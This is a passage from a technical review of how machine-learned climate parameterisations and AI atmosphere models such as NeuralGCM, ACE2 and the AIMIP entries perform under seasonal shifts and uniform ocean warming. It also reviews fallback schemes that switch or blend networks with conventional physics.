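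Leaving out seasons also makes the training data less varied, and variety seemed to help Beucler and colleagues' networks and may have helped Han and colleagues' hybrid. In the middle latitudes, where winter and summer differ greatly, predicting unseen seasons may well be harder for a network than predicting a climate a few degrees warmer would be for one trained on the whole year.

Holding back a season is probably too mild a test for the tropics, where the sea usually warms and cools by only a few degrees over the year. With 4 degrees of warming, much of the tropical sea becomes hotter than anywhere in the training data, as it did on Rasp and colleagues' aquaplanet. No season contains columns over water that hot, so the test cannot show what a network would predict for them.

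The height of the sun also changes between seasons, but not with warming. At 45°N, the noon sun is about 22° above the horizon in late December and 68° in late June. Snow cover and the reflectivity of the ground also change much more between seasons than they would with moderate warming. A network could therefore fail the seasonal test because it handles unfamiliar sunlight badly, which would not matter in a warmer climate. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that sunlight explained one of the exceptions in their results.

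A network can also do well on an unseen season but badly in a warmer climate. In the middle latitudes, the air tends to be warmer at times of year when the sun is higher, so a network could use the sun's height as a partial substitute for temperature or humidity. This might work well in an unseen summer, when the sun is higher and the air is warmer, but badly in a warmer world's January, when the air is warmer but the sun is as low as before.

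All the tests were also offline. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues gave every architecture inputs close to those of the configuration in which the Squeezeformer crashed within ten simulated days in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*. Even an error ratio of 1 on every season would not have ruled out that crash.

The seasonal test is still useful as a warning, though a good result is harder to interpret than a bad one. If a design can't predict summer in a place where it was trained on the other three seasons, there is little reason to trust it with unfamiliar columns in general.

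### Separate networks for clear and cloudy skies

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also looked for a design that loses less accuracy. They limited this experiment to the northern middle latitudes and to two of the 308 outputs: the sunlight absorbed at the surface and the infrared radiation reaching it from above. Each model received 12 inputs, including temperature, humidity and cloud near the surface, incoming sunlight, the sun's height and the reflectivity of the ground.

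One model was a physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers. It calculates each output once for a clear sky and once for a cloudy one, then mixes the two according to an estimate of cloudiness between 0 and 1. If the absorbed sunlight would be 400 W/m² under a clear sky and 160 W/m² under cloud, and the cloudiness is 0.25, the formula gives

0.75 × 400 + 0.25 × 160 = 340 W/m²

Each sunlight value is the product of the incoming sunlight, a factor for the sun's height, the share that gets through the air, and the share the ground does not reflect. The infrared values use the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which a body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature.

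The compositional network keeps this division but replaces the formulas with four small networks, one for each combination of output and sky condition. It is called compositional because it handles new situations by recombining familiar parts. The mixing weights come from the fitted physical formula and stay fixed while the four networks train. Each network receives only the inputs its task needs, so the sunlight networks don't receive temperature and the infrared networks don't receive sunlight.

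They compared both with a plain network and a small Squeezeformer, using ten seeds for each network. In the table, "skill" means R² in the training season, and "robustness" means how little the error ratio rises in other seasons.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Robustness | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical formula | 38 | Highest | Lowest |
| Compositional network | 2.1 million | Higher than the other networks | Well above the formula |
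| Plain network | 8.4 million | Low | High |
| Squeezeformer | 7.6 million | Low | High |

The models ranked in much the same order whichever season they trained on. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that dividing the task on physical grounds makes a network more robust but modestly reduces its skill.

In the appendix, however, the plain network remained more skilful than the robust models in every season, including the ones it had not trained on, although it lost more accuracy than they did. The robustness measure compares each model's error with that model's own baseline, so a model can score well by being equally inaccurate everywhere. For example, a formula with an error of 5 in both seasons has a ratio of 1.0. A network with an error of 3, where a version trained on that season would have an error of 2, has a ratio of 1.5 but is still the better choice. The abstract's statement that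 the division "substantially" improves out-of-distribution performance is therefore true of the error ratio but not of accuracy compared with the plain network.

It is also unclear which feature made the compositional network more robust, because it differs from the plain network in its division by sky, choice of inputs, size and use of dropout. Removing sunlight from the infrared parts may account for much of the gain, since unfamiliar sunlight can then no longer disturb the infrared prediction. This would help less in a warmer climate, where temperature changes but sunlight stays the same. Keeping temperature out of the sunlight parts is more promising there.

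The division is rather crude because the models receive the amount of cloud only at the lowest level, so a thick cloud several kilometres up can look like a clear sky unless the humidity near the ground reveals it. A version that took the whole column as input might be more accurate and more robust, but it would have to represent many more kinds of cloud.

Surface radiation is also easier to extrapolate than storms. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, warming a perfect emitter from 27°C to 31°C increases its radiation by 25.0 W/m². Linear extrapolation from 27°C gives 24.5 W/m², so a network that extrapolates linearly would make only a small error. Storms respond much more sharply to temperature and humidity, and nobody has such a compact and reliable formula for them. Dividing convection into parts would also require deciding what the parts are, and Stanley-Clamp and colleagues consider learning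 the division from data a substantially harder problem.

They leave open whether a skilful model that deteriorates is better than a less skilful one that stays the same. For a climate projection, the sensible choice is whichever has the smaller error in the climate of interest. If the plain network's error keeps growing faster than the others' as conditions change, the compositional network or even the formula would eventually become more accurate, but no season in this experiment differed enough from the training seasons for that to happen.

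## NeuralGCM and other models trained on observed weather, tested with warmer oceans

Seasonal changes do not make tropical water 4 degrees warmer than it is today, but several groups have tested a different family of models with warmer oceans. These models learned from a record of observed weather instead of a cloud simulation. When researchers raise the temperature of the whole ocean by 2 or 4 degrees, some of the models respond much like physics-based models, while others simulate cooler land. The best studied is NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid model.

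### How NeuralGCM learns

ClimSim networks learn offline, from stored columns that come with the correct tendencies. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, trained NeuralGCM's network while it was running inside the host model:

1. The model starts from the state of the atmosphere at some moment in ERA5, the reanalysis described earlier.
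2. The dynamical core, which solves the equations of motion, calculates how the air moves. The network adds tendencies for everything else, including clouds, radiation and turbulence, one column at a time.
3. The two repeat this for a forecast of six hours at first, and up to five days later in training.
4. The training program compares the forecast with ERA5 and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

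The last step needs a differentiable core, meaning that the program can calculate how a small change in any of the network's parameters would affect a forecast hundreds of steps later. Training can then correct errors that hardly affect an offline score. For example, the earlier bias of 0.001 K per half-hour step adds up to 0.24 K over five days.

NeuralGCM's network is trained on the weather that followed each starting state, without being given the correct tendencies, so it doesn't inherit the flaws of a cloud-resolving model. But it probably learns to compensate for flaws in its own host model, whose grid cells are 2.8° wide in most of the climate runs, and that compensation may be wrong in another climate. The network also has no input for carbon dioxide or ozone.

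Training on forecasts did not make the model fully stable. With observed sea temperatures, 22 of 37 simulations completed 40 years. Later users hold the global average surface pressure fixed, which improves stability.

### From one degree of warming to four

Kochkov and colleagues also ran NeuralGCM for 34 years with the sea 1, 2 and 4 K warmer, starting from eight different dates at each level of warming. Six of the eight runs finished at both +1 K and +2 K, and four finished at +4 K. At +1 K and +2 K, the response was broadly like that of CESM, a physics-based model. The tropical air warmed most at high altitude, the poles warmed more than average, and the southern jet stream moved towards the pole. At +4 K the pattern was very different, and the team judged it unrealistic.

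The warmer runs also drifted. After 34 years, the +1K run differed by about 0.25 K from a temperature exactly 1 K above the unwarmed run. These comparisons used one simulation per level of warming, all started from the same date, from which the simulations stayed stable at every level.

In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with a later version, trained on data from 2001–2018 and on satellite measurements of rain. They ran three 36-year simulations at each of two levels of warming, plus sets of 20 one-year simulations, and compared these simulations with seven physics-based models at +4K. The table gives global averages per degree of ocean warming.

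| Simulations | Warming of the air near the surface | Increase in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models, +4K | 1.05 K | 3.4% |
| NeuralGCM, +2K, 36 years | 0.97 K | 4.2% |
| NeuralGCM, +4K, 36 years | 0.75 K | 4.1% |
| NeuralGCM, +2K, one year | 0.94 K | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, +4K, one year | 0.89 K | 3.7% |

At +4K, the air near the surface warms by 3.0 degrees in NeuralGCM's long runs and by 4.2 degrees in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues conclude that NeuralGCM's temperature response closely matches that of the physics-based models, but their figure of 0.86 K is the average of the two sets of long runs and doesn't show the decline between them. They attribute the weaker warming to NeuralGCM's lack of land feedbacks. The missing feedbacks should weaken the response at +2K as well, so they don't explain the drop at +4K. Drift may be part of the reason, since the 36-year runs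 warm less than the one-year runs at +4K but not at +2K, although these two sets of runs also use different sea temperatures.

NeuralGCM's winds differ more from those of the physics-based models. In the physics-based models, the jet streams of both hemispheres move towards the poles by 0.38° of latitude per degree of warming. NeuralGCM's northern jet doesn't move significantly, and its southern jet moves 0.64° per degree towards the equator. Kochkov and colleagues had seen the southern jet move towards the pole, so this result may depend on the version of the model.

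NeuralGCM also cools the tropical lower stratosphere too much. Chen and colleagues traced this to a slow circulation in which air rises over the tropics and sinks at higher latitudes. Rising air expands and cools, and sinking air compresses and warms. In NeuralGCM, warming the sea greatly strengthens this circulation, so air above the tropics cools and air at the same height farther from the equator warms. In the physics-based models the effect is small.

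It is less clear why the circulation strengthens. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network learned a coincidental association. Over the period that ERA5 covers, the sea warmed while the stratosphere cooled, mainly because carbon dioxide increased and ozone declined. The network receives neither as an input, so it could only associate the cooling with the warmer sea. Its training also covered just four levels in the stratosphere. If they are right, the core solved the equations of motion correctly, but the network gave it the wrong heating and forces.

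### Eight models under the same rules

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) gave models of this kind a common test. Under the rules in *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), the learned parts train only on ERA5 for 1979–2014, and the models then simulate 1979–2024 from observed sea temperatures and sea ice. The rules exclude carbon dioxide as an input because a network can infer the date from its steady rise and memorise when particular El Niños happened. The organisers also asked for runs with the sea 2 and 4 degrees warmer.

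Six groups submitted eight models. In physics-based models, land warms more than the sea, and the last column shows which of the eight reproduced this.

| Model | Developer | Method | Air temperature over a warmer sea and over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM and NeuralGCM-HRD (finer output) | Google | Equations of motion plus a network | Close to a physics-based model |
| DLESyM | University of Washington, NVIDIA | Fully learned, six-hour steps | Close to a physics-based model |
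| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather | Fully learned, from daily averages | Warms, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Ai2 | Fully learned, six-hour steps | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Generates each snapshot separately from the sea temperature and other inputs | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |
| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | Fully learned, one-month steps | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |

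The version of NeuralGCM in AIMIP seems to do better at +4K than the versions that Kochkov and Chen tested. But Henn and colleagues compare maps of surface temperature and rain, not the jets or the stratosphere, where many of the earlier errors were.

Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, measured the disagreement among five of the models, leaving out cBottle and MD-1.5. For monthly land temperature, the variance between models rose from 0.73 K² in the training period to 1.42 K² at +2K, so the typical difference from the group's average grew from about 0.85 to 1.2 degrees. ACE2.1 diverged most from the others. Landsberg and colleagues subtracted each model's long-term average before calculating the variance, so these figures may leave out much of the disagreement about the warming itself.

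The models also differ in how much past warming they reproduce. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, found that land warmed by 0.96 K between 1981 and 2014 in ERA5. Physics-based models gave 0.63 to 1.06 K. AIMIP's models ranged from a cooling of 0.28 K to a warming of 1.18 K, although all of them had trained on most of those years.

The models differ less in their rainfall response. *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (Zhang and Merlis, 2025) compared NeuralGCM and earlier versions of ACE2 and cBottle with AM4, a physics-based model, at +2K. Global rainfall increased by roughly 3% per degree in all of them. This agreement is impressive but partly luck. Heavy tropical rain begins once a column holds about 50 mm of water vapour, and in AM4 that threshold rose by around 10 mm with the warming. NeuralGCM came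 closest to this shift. A threshold that rises too little makes it rain too often, but all three learned models also produced too small an increase in the most humid columns, and the two errors partly cancelled.

### Why some models cool the land

The original ACE2 had carbon dioxide as an input. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2*, reported that it reproduced 80 years of temperature trends, but that its separate responses to sea temperature and carbon dioxide were "not entirely realistic". Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, attributed similar failures in other versions of ACE to the training data. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide had risen together in those data, so the network could not learn their separate effects.

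Baxter and colleagues tested this by running ACE2 with observed sea temperatures and a fixed amount of carbon dioxide. Its land warming disappeared, while physics-based models in a similar test kept about two thirds of theirs, because a warmer sea heats the land through the air. ACE2 had evidently learned to warm the land in response to carbon dioxide. A +4K test leaves carbon dioxide unchanged, so it doesn't trigger that response. Clark and colleagues then trained a version on simulations in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature varied independently, and it performed well in the +4K test.

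This explanation doesn't apply to ACE2.1, which has no carbon dioxide input and still cools the land when the oceans are warmed. Removing the misleading input was not enough for the network to learn correctly how the ocean affects land temperature.

Another possible cause is what the models receive as "sea temperature" over land. cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 and both ArchesWeather models fill in the land points with constants that do not change when the sea warms. On a +4K map, the land therefore looks 4 degrees colder relative to the sea than before. DLESyM interpolates between the oceans instead, so the filled values warm with the sea, which may be why its land warms properly. But the ArchesWeather models did not cool the land despite their constant filling. ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM, which need no filling, behaved in opposite ways. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors must matter too.

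Gavin Schmidt offers a more general explanation, based on persistence. Tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a network trained on forecasts learns to keep the atmosphere much as it is. If the ocean suddenly becomes warmer, the network still does this instead of warming the air as a physics-based model would. Schmidt mentions early results suggesting that training on nearly random ocean temperatures could help.

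Taken literally, this explanation can account for a delay but not a permanent error. Suppose a model closes only 1% of the gap between the current temperature and the correct one at each six-hour step. After 100 days, or 400 steps, less than 2% of the gap is left, whereas AIMIP's averages cover 46 years. Persistence could still cause a permanent error indirectly. If today's weather already predicts most of tomorrow's, training does little to teach the network exactly how the sea affects the air, so the model may settle at the wrong temperature.

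That could be what happened to ACE2.1, but it can't be what happened to cBottle, which generates each snapshot without using the previous one. Baxter and colleagues found signs of memorisation there instead. cBottle-1.3 reproduced a cycle in the winds high above the equator almost perfectly up to 2014, the last year of its training data, and not at all afterwards. Persistence doesn't seem to affect NeuralGCM much either. When Kochkov and colleagues warmed the sea by 4 degrees, NeuralGCM's air temperature about 1.4 km up adjusted as quickly as a physics-based model's.

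### Whether the equations of motion help

Zhang and Merlis think that NeuralGCM's dynamical core may be why it simulates land warming correctly. High in the atmosphere, winds and waves even out temperature differences, so warming above the sea spreads to the air above the land. Over the sea, the air aloft warms more than the surface, because moister air releases more heat as its water vapor condenses. This effect is weaker over dry land, so the ground has to warm more to match the warming aloft. NeuralGCM calculates the spreading with equations that hold in any climate, while a fully learned model has to learn it from examples. NeuralGCM also reproduced the strong warming of the upper tropical troposphere, which was much too weak in ACE2 and cBottle.

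They add that the difference could come from the training instead, because the versions they compared were trained on different data. ACE2, for example, was trained on reanalysis going back to 1940. AIMIP mostly removes this problem by training every model on nearly the same years of ERA5, and NeuralGCM still did far better over land than ACE2.1. Training data are therefore unlikely to explain that gap, but the two models also differ in their networks, the length of their training forecasts and their treatment of land.

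Other results show that equations of motion are neither necessary nor sufficient:

- DLESyM has none and got the surface warming about right, possibly with help from its land inputs.
- Clark and colleagues' version of ACE has none either, and it handled +4K after training on more varied simulations.
- All of Lin and colleagues' 1,320 hybrids had them, and most crashed within a year at +4K.

Han and colleagues' hybrid ran well for ten years at +4K. It kept a physical radiation scheme, which NeuralGCM lacks, and that may have helped. But the hybrid was trained on a multi-scale model and judged against that same model, while NeuralGCM was trained on reanalysis and judged against other climate models. The effect of the radiation scheme therefore can't be separated from the effects of the training data and the models used for comparison.

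A dynamical core probably helps where the correct response depends on air carrying heat from one place to another, as with land warming. It protects much less against errors in the heating that the network supplies. The cleanest test would be to train the same network on the same data with and without a core, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### The dispute over warming the whole ocean equally

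A typical +4K run warms the ocean by the same amount everywhere and leaves sea ice and carbon dioxide unchanged, a combination that will never occur. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues prefer seasonal tests partly for this reason. Henn and colleagues, who included uniform warming in AIMIP, accept that the results may reveal little about how useful a model is near today's climate, and that no observations exist to check them against. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) instead tests ACE's response to patterns of ocean warming.

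Zhang and Merlis defend the uniform test as a standard experiment that climate scientists have used since 1990. It is easy to set up, the atmosphere adjusts quickly, and physicists understand the main changes well. Physics-based models agree closely on some questions. The standard deviation of surface warming among Chen and colleagues' seven models was only 0.04 K per degree, so NeuralGCM's long +4K runs, which were 0.30 K below their average, are clearly outside the range. Ringer, Bodas-Salcedo and Webb, in *Global and regional climate feedbacks in response to uniform warming and cooling*, found that all nine of their models resisted 4 degrees of warming less strongly than 4 degrees of cooling. The test has no agreed answer for clouds, because physics-based models differ widely on them.

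The critics are right that a +4K run poorly predicts a model's errors in a realistic projection. But in AIMIP, the three models that cooled the land in that run, ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, also missed much of the warming that occurred in 2015–2024, after their training data ended. Baxter and colleagues found that these models made land 0.85 to 1.1 degrees too cold in that decade. AIMIP had six models, counting related versions as one. If two unrelated tests each failed three of the six, they would fail the same three only 1 time in 20.

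The uniform test also reveals errors that a comparison with the past can miss. The ArchesWeather models followed the recent warming fairly well but did not produce the extra warming over land at +2K and +4K. The original ACE2 matched the historical trends but tied much of the warming to the wrong input, which a comparison with those trends alone could not have revealed.

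## Training on several climates, and falling back on physics in unfamiliar states

A network doesn't have to extrapolate to a warmer climate if its training data include one, which is why the networks trained on two climates in 2018 worked in both. Where no such data exist, the host model can check whether a column looks unlike the training data and, if so, use a conventional formula instead of the network. Neither approach requires rewriting the inputs. Researchers have tested training on several climates with seas up to 8 degrees warmer than today's, but the main tests of the fallback all used roughly today's climate.

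### One network for four climates

In 2022, researchers at Ai2 and the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory trained one network on four climates and ran it online in all of them. The network corrected a conventional model instead of replacing one of its parameterisations. The model had cells about 200 km across, and the corrections were meant to make it behave more like the same model with cells of about 25 km.

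The team ran the 25 km version for two years in each climate, with the sea 4 degrees colder than today, unchanged, 4 degrees warmer and 8 degrees warmer. They then ran the 200 km version while constantly pulling it towards the finer run:

correction = (fine-grid value − coarse-grid value) ÷ 3 hours

If a coarse cell is at 280.0 K and the finer run averages 280.3 K over the same area, the correction is 0.1 K per hour. The network learned to predict these corrections for temperature and humidity from the column alone. It trained on about 8.8 million columns, a quarter from each of four climates. A random forest predicted the radiation reaching the ground.

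The team trained the network with four seeds and ran each version for 15 months in every climate. They then extended the runs with the best seed to just over five years. None of the runs crashed or drifted. In the long runs, the corrections reduced the error in the pattern of rainfall over land by 8 to 28%, depending on the climate, and the error in land surface temperature by 19 to 25%. Rainfall over the ocean was about as accurate as without the corrections. These figures may slightly overstate the improvement, because they come from the best of four seeds.

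The runs were probably stable for reasons other than training on four climates. Earlier versions tended to drift or crash after a few months, until the team removed the top 25 of 79 levels from the network's inputs and shrank its corrections at those levels. The conventional formulas also kept running alongside the network, so it had less to predict than a network that replaces a cloud-resolving model.

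The team tested the network only in climates it was trained on. The experiment shows that one network can serve four climates, but not how well it would work in a fifth. The network would probably work with a sea 2 degrees warmer, since Rasp and colleagues' mixed network handled the temperatures between its two training climates. But all four climates had the same carbon dioxide and sea ice, and a real future climate would differ in both.

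### Taking the warm climate from a cheaper model

Bhouri, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-fidelity climate model parameterization for better generalization and extrapolation*, did hold a climate back. They assumed that a modeller can afford a multi-scale simulation of today's climate but not of a warmer one, and used a conventional model for the warm part:

| Purpose | Model | Sea temperature | Length |
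|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Multi-scale (SPCAM5) | Today's | 3 months |
| Training | Conventional (CAM5) | +8K | 1 year |
| Testing | Multi-scale (SPCAM5) | +4K | 1 year |

Their design has two networks in a row. One takes the column and predicts the tendencies that CAM5's formulas would return. The other takes those tendencies and predicts what the cloud-resolving model would have returned instead. Both train at the same time, to minimise

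total error = error of the CAM5 network on CAM5 data + error of the whole chain on multi-scale data

When Bhouri and colleagues trained the CAM5 network by itself and then froze it, the chain was almost the same as a network trained only on the multi-scale data. They trained 128 such chains, averaged the predictions, and used their spread to measure uncertainty.

The chain may work because the converting network receives only tendencies, which change much less with warming than the column's humidity does. On average, humidity in the +4K data was about 2 standard deviations above its mean in the present-day multi-scale data, while the heating tendency had hardly changed.

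In the offline test at +4K, the chains had an average R² of 0.62 for heating, with positive scores at every level. For moistening between 250 and 750 hPa, where it matters most for clouds, the average was 0.73. Networks trained only on the three months of today's climate often scored below zero. The CAM5 network alone usually scored in between, so the chains gained something from the multi-scale data, even though those data contained no warming.

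These scores aren't comparable with CERA's much lower 0.53 at +4K, because Bhouri and colleagues calculated R² from daily averages, which smooth out much of the variation that is hard to predict. The comparison with networks trained on today's climate is also a little unfair, because those networks were trained only on data from February to April but tested on a whole year. At 259 hPa they did badly even in the months they had trained on, so warming must be responsible for much of the error there. At 494 hPa they did clearly worse in the other months, so some of the chain's advantage probably comes from training on all four seasons.

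The test also involves less extrapolation than the title suggests. A sea 4 degrees warmer than today's lies between today's sea and the +8K sea in the CAM5 data. This training set is sensibly designed, but only the conversion from CAM5 to the multi-scale model has to extrapolate.

That conversion is the main weakness. The chain learns how CAM5 differs from the multi-scale model in today's climate and relies on that difference staying much the same. If CAM5's errors change with warming, the training data contain no sign of it. Over the south-east Pacific, the South Atlantic and the Sahara, the converted heating at 494 hPa was less accurate than the unconverted prediction. Bhouri and colleagues suggest that the CAM5 network is better for shallow clouds and the full chain for deep storms. They haven't tested the chains online.

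### Random ocean temperatures

Another proposal is to train on ocean temperatures that could never occur in reality. Gavin Schmidt mentions early results with nearly random temperatures, but these are unpublished, come from a recent workshop at Ai2 in Seattle and concern models of the whole atmosphere. If ocean temperatures change suddenly and at random, the previous day's atmosphere is less useful for predicting the next, so learning the ocean's effect improves the network's predictions more. Physics-based models would have to produce the training data in runs very different from the usual ones, which Schmidt considers feasible.

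Random oceans would add unusual combinations of surface conditions and air aloft to a learned parameterisation's training data, but they wouldn't remove every misleading link. Storms would still carry vapour up to the tropopause, so a network could use that vapour to predict rain, as Brenowitz and Bretherton's did.

Random patches alone wouldn't supply a warm climate either. Suppose that the tropical ocean consists of 100 patches, and that each is randomly warmer or cooler than normal by typically 4 degrees. The average over all of them then changes by only about

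4 ÷ √100 = 0.4 degrees

Winds even out temperatures high above the tropics, so changing only the pattern of ocean temperatures would leave the air there about as warm as it is today. To produce columns like those of a +4K climate, the experiment would also have to vary the ocean's average temperature.

### What the extra climates cost

A network can learn from a warmer climate only after someone has simulated it. To cover four climates, the Ai2 team used a less realistic reference model than in its earlier work. The earlier model had 3 km cells, but the team could run it for only 40 days. The 25 km model let them simulate two years in each climate, but it still uses formulas for convection. In today's climate, its error in average rainfall, measured against observations, is 30% lower than the 200 km version's, but there are no observations to check it against at +8K.

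Simulating a warmer climate for training doesn't always take a prohibitive amount of computing. A low-resolution warm run for the proposed extension of ClimSim would take less than a day of computing. Errors in the warm simulation are harder to avoid, because the network learns to reproduce them. A +4K test wouldn't reveal these errors if its reference answers came from the same climate model.

Models trained on observations, such as NeuralGCM, can't use this approach directly, because there are no observations of the future. Adding simulated warm years to the observed record could teach a network the simulation's biases as if they were effects of warming. Bhouri and colleagues' chain is one way to keep two sources apart, but it requires a climate that both sources cover, so that the differences between them can be measured.

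### Switching the network off

Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, started from the same 200 km model, with a network that corrects it towards a 3 km simulation of one year. They added a switch:

rate of change = physics + switch × network's correction

The switch is 1 if the column resembles the training data and 0 if it doesn't. At 0, the conventional model runs without the correction.

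They tried two ways of setting it. The min-max detector records the lowest and highest temperature at each of the 79 levels in training, and switches the network off if any level falls outside its range. The other detector, a one-class support vector machine, compares the whole column with a stored selection of training columns:

score = sum over stored columns of weight × exp(−γ × squared distance)

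A stored column adds less to the new column's score the farther away it is, and almost nothing at large distances. The constant γ sets how quickly the contribution shrinks. If the score is below a cutoff, the network is off.

A two-level column shows why the second method is better. Suppose the stored columns are (0, 0) and (2, 2) in standardised units, each with a weight of 0.5, and γ is 1. The new column (0.2, 0) scores 0.48 because it is close to a stored one. The column (2, 0) scores only 0.02 because it is warm at one level and cold at the other, a combination that never occurred in training. The min-max detector accepts both because every value lies between 0 and 2.

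These results are from their year-long runs in today's climate. Errors are relative to the 3 km simulation, and temperature is at 850 hPa.

| Run | Columns switched off | Temperature error | Rainfall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | – | 2.09 K | 1.78 mm/day |
| Corrects temperature and humidity | 0% | 1.86 K | 1.43 mm/day |
| Also corrects wind | 0% | Crashed after 38 days | Crashed after 38 days |
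| Also corrects wind, min-max detector | 36% | 5.15 K | 3.57 mm/day |
| Also corrects wind, support vector machine on temperature | 40% | 1.58 K | 1.40 mm/day |
| Also corrects wind, support vector machine on temperature and humidity | 51% | 1.53 K | 1.24 mm/day |

The instability in the table came from a mistake in how the wind corrections were applied, so the table is weaker evidence than it looks that the detector can rescue an unstable network. The group later discovered that it had applied the corrections upside down, with the correction for the lowest level going to the highest and so on. After it fixed the mistake, correcting the wind no longer made the model unstable.

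The detector was still useful in the repaired model, where it switched off the network in about 21% of columns. It reduced the worst seed's errors by up to 60%, depending on the quantity, and left the best seed about as good as before, so it mainly helps by making a bad network less harmful. This also happened in the original runs, where the support vector machine contained most of the damage from a bug that the team didn't know about.

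### Blending by predicted error

*Beyond the Training Data* puts a network trained on the high-resolution ClimSim data into ICON and gradually blends it with ICON's conventional convection scheme, instead of switching between the two. The researchers first subtracted the heating due to radiation from the training data, because ICON calculates radiation separately.

The network estimates its own error for each output, using the confidence loss from the ClimSim contest. The researchers averaged the predicted errors over all outputs and recorded how they were distributed in a set of ClimSim columns kept aside for validation. When the network runs in ICON, each new column gets a percentile q, the percentage of validation columns with a smaller predicted error. Two settings, p₀ and p₁, turn the percentile into a weight:

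weight = 1 − (q − p₀) ÷ (p₁ − p₀), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

tendency = weight × network + (1 − weight) × conventional scheme

With the settings 10 and 60, the network gets full control of any column below the 10th percentile and none above the 60th. Suppose that a column is at the 50th percentile, and that the network predicts heating of 6 K per day and the conventional scheme 4 K. The weight is 1 − 40 ÷ 50 = 0.2, so the heating is

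0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 K per day

At the 20th percentile, the weight would be 0.8 and the heating 5.6 K per day.

The researchers compared the results with observed rainfall and with temperatures from ERA5. These are the errors (RMSE) of the blend with settings 10 and 60:

| Measure | Conventional scheme | Network alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall by latitude, 1 year | 0.49 mm/day | 0.60 mm/day | 0.39 mm/day |
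| Rainfall by latitude, 20 years | 0.38 mm/day | 0.46 mm/day | 0.38 mm/day |
| Map of rainfall, 20 years | 1.35 mm/day | 1.36 mm/day | 1.48 mm/day |
| Map of temperature, 20 years | 1.37 K | 1.88 K | 1.54 K |

The blend does clearly better in the one-year run partly because the researchers chose these settings for having the lowest error on that measure. Over 20 years, the advantage disappears, and the blend's maps are worse than the conventional scheme's. However, ICON has had years of tuning with its conventional scheme, and nobody has retuned it for the network.

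Blending didn't make the simulations stable in the long run, and the original versions became unstable after one and a half to three years. The researchers then added random noise to the inputs during further training, which teaches a network to respond smoothly when its input column is slightly wrong. After that, both the blend and the network alone ran for 20 years. Because the blend runs both schemes at every step, the coupled model is about half as fast as ordinary ICON.

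These runs are a harder test than most because moving from one climate model to another is a distribution shift. But they cover only the conditions of 1979–1998 and 2010, and the paper includes no run in a warmer climate.

### Whether a network can detect its own errors

A network learns to estimate its error from the columns in its training data. When a warmer climate produces columns unlike those, the prediction and the error estimate are both extrapolations and may fail together.

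*Beyond the Training Data* contains a hint that this happens. If the predicted errors in ICON had the same distribution as in the validation data, the average weight with settings 10 and 60 would be 0.35. Predicted errors should be larger in an unfamiliar model, which would make the weight lower. The actual average was 0.67. With an upper setting of 70, it was 0.71 instead of the expected 0.40, and with 80, it was 0.76 instead of 0.45. ICON's columns may be easier to predict, for example if its storms are less intense, but nobody can check because no cloud-resolving model was running in ICON to supply the correct answers. The researchers suspect that the network's confidence is too high.

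The error estimate also seems to measure how hard a state is to predict at least as much as how unfamiliar it is. The network's weight was close to 1 near the poles and lowest in moist, unstable tropical air, where storms are hard to predict even with plenty of training data. A column from a warmer climate could be unfamiliar without seeming especially hard to predict.

The spread between many networks' predictions can also be used to estimate error, and Bhouri and colleagues tested this at +4K. For networks trained only on today's climate, the spread in heating was too large at 259 hPa and too small at 761 hPa across the tropics and middle latitudes. For the chains also trained on warm CAM5 data, the spread matched the pattern of their real errors much better.

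Sanford and colleagues' detector avoids this problem because it measures distance from the training data without relying on the network's output. *Beyond the Training Data* accepts that such a detector might be more reliable outside the training range, but prefers the error estimate because it is easier to build. However, a state can be far from the training data in ways that don't make the network less accurate. Han and colleagues' hybrid ran well for ten years at +4K using ordinary specific humidity, and a detector of this kind would probably have switched its network off over much of the tropics. Measuring distance in relative humidity and buoyancy might cause fewer false alarms, but none of these studies tried it.

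### When the fallback does most of the work

Even with a perfect detector, the network might rarely be used. Sanford and colleagues' best runs switched the network off in 40 to 51% of columns in today's climate, although the wind bug probably inflated those figures. On Rasp and colleagues' aquaplanet, 4 degrees of warming made the sea across a third of the planet hotter than anywhere in the training data. A min-max detector would probably switch the network off across most of that tropical area.

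The hybrid would then be about as good as a conventional model in the tropics, which is at least safe. But it would lose much of the benefit the network was meant to provide, such as the more realistic increase in heavy rain in Han and colleagues' hybrid.

A partial handover can also distort the simulated change. *Beyond the Training Data* predicts that the network's weight will fall as the climate warms and describes this as a strength, but warns that the two schemes have different biases. Suppose the network gives 6 mm of rain per day in some region and the conventional scheme gives 5 mm, and neither amount changes with warming. If the network's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.40, the blended rainfall falls from 5.67 to 5.40 mm per day, a drop of almost 5% caused entirely by the handover. Anyone using such a hybrid for projections would need to record the weights, and ideally repeat the run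 with the weights fixed.

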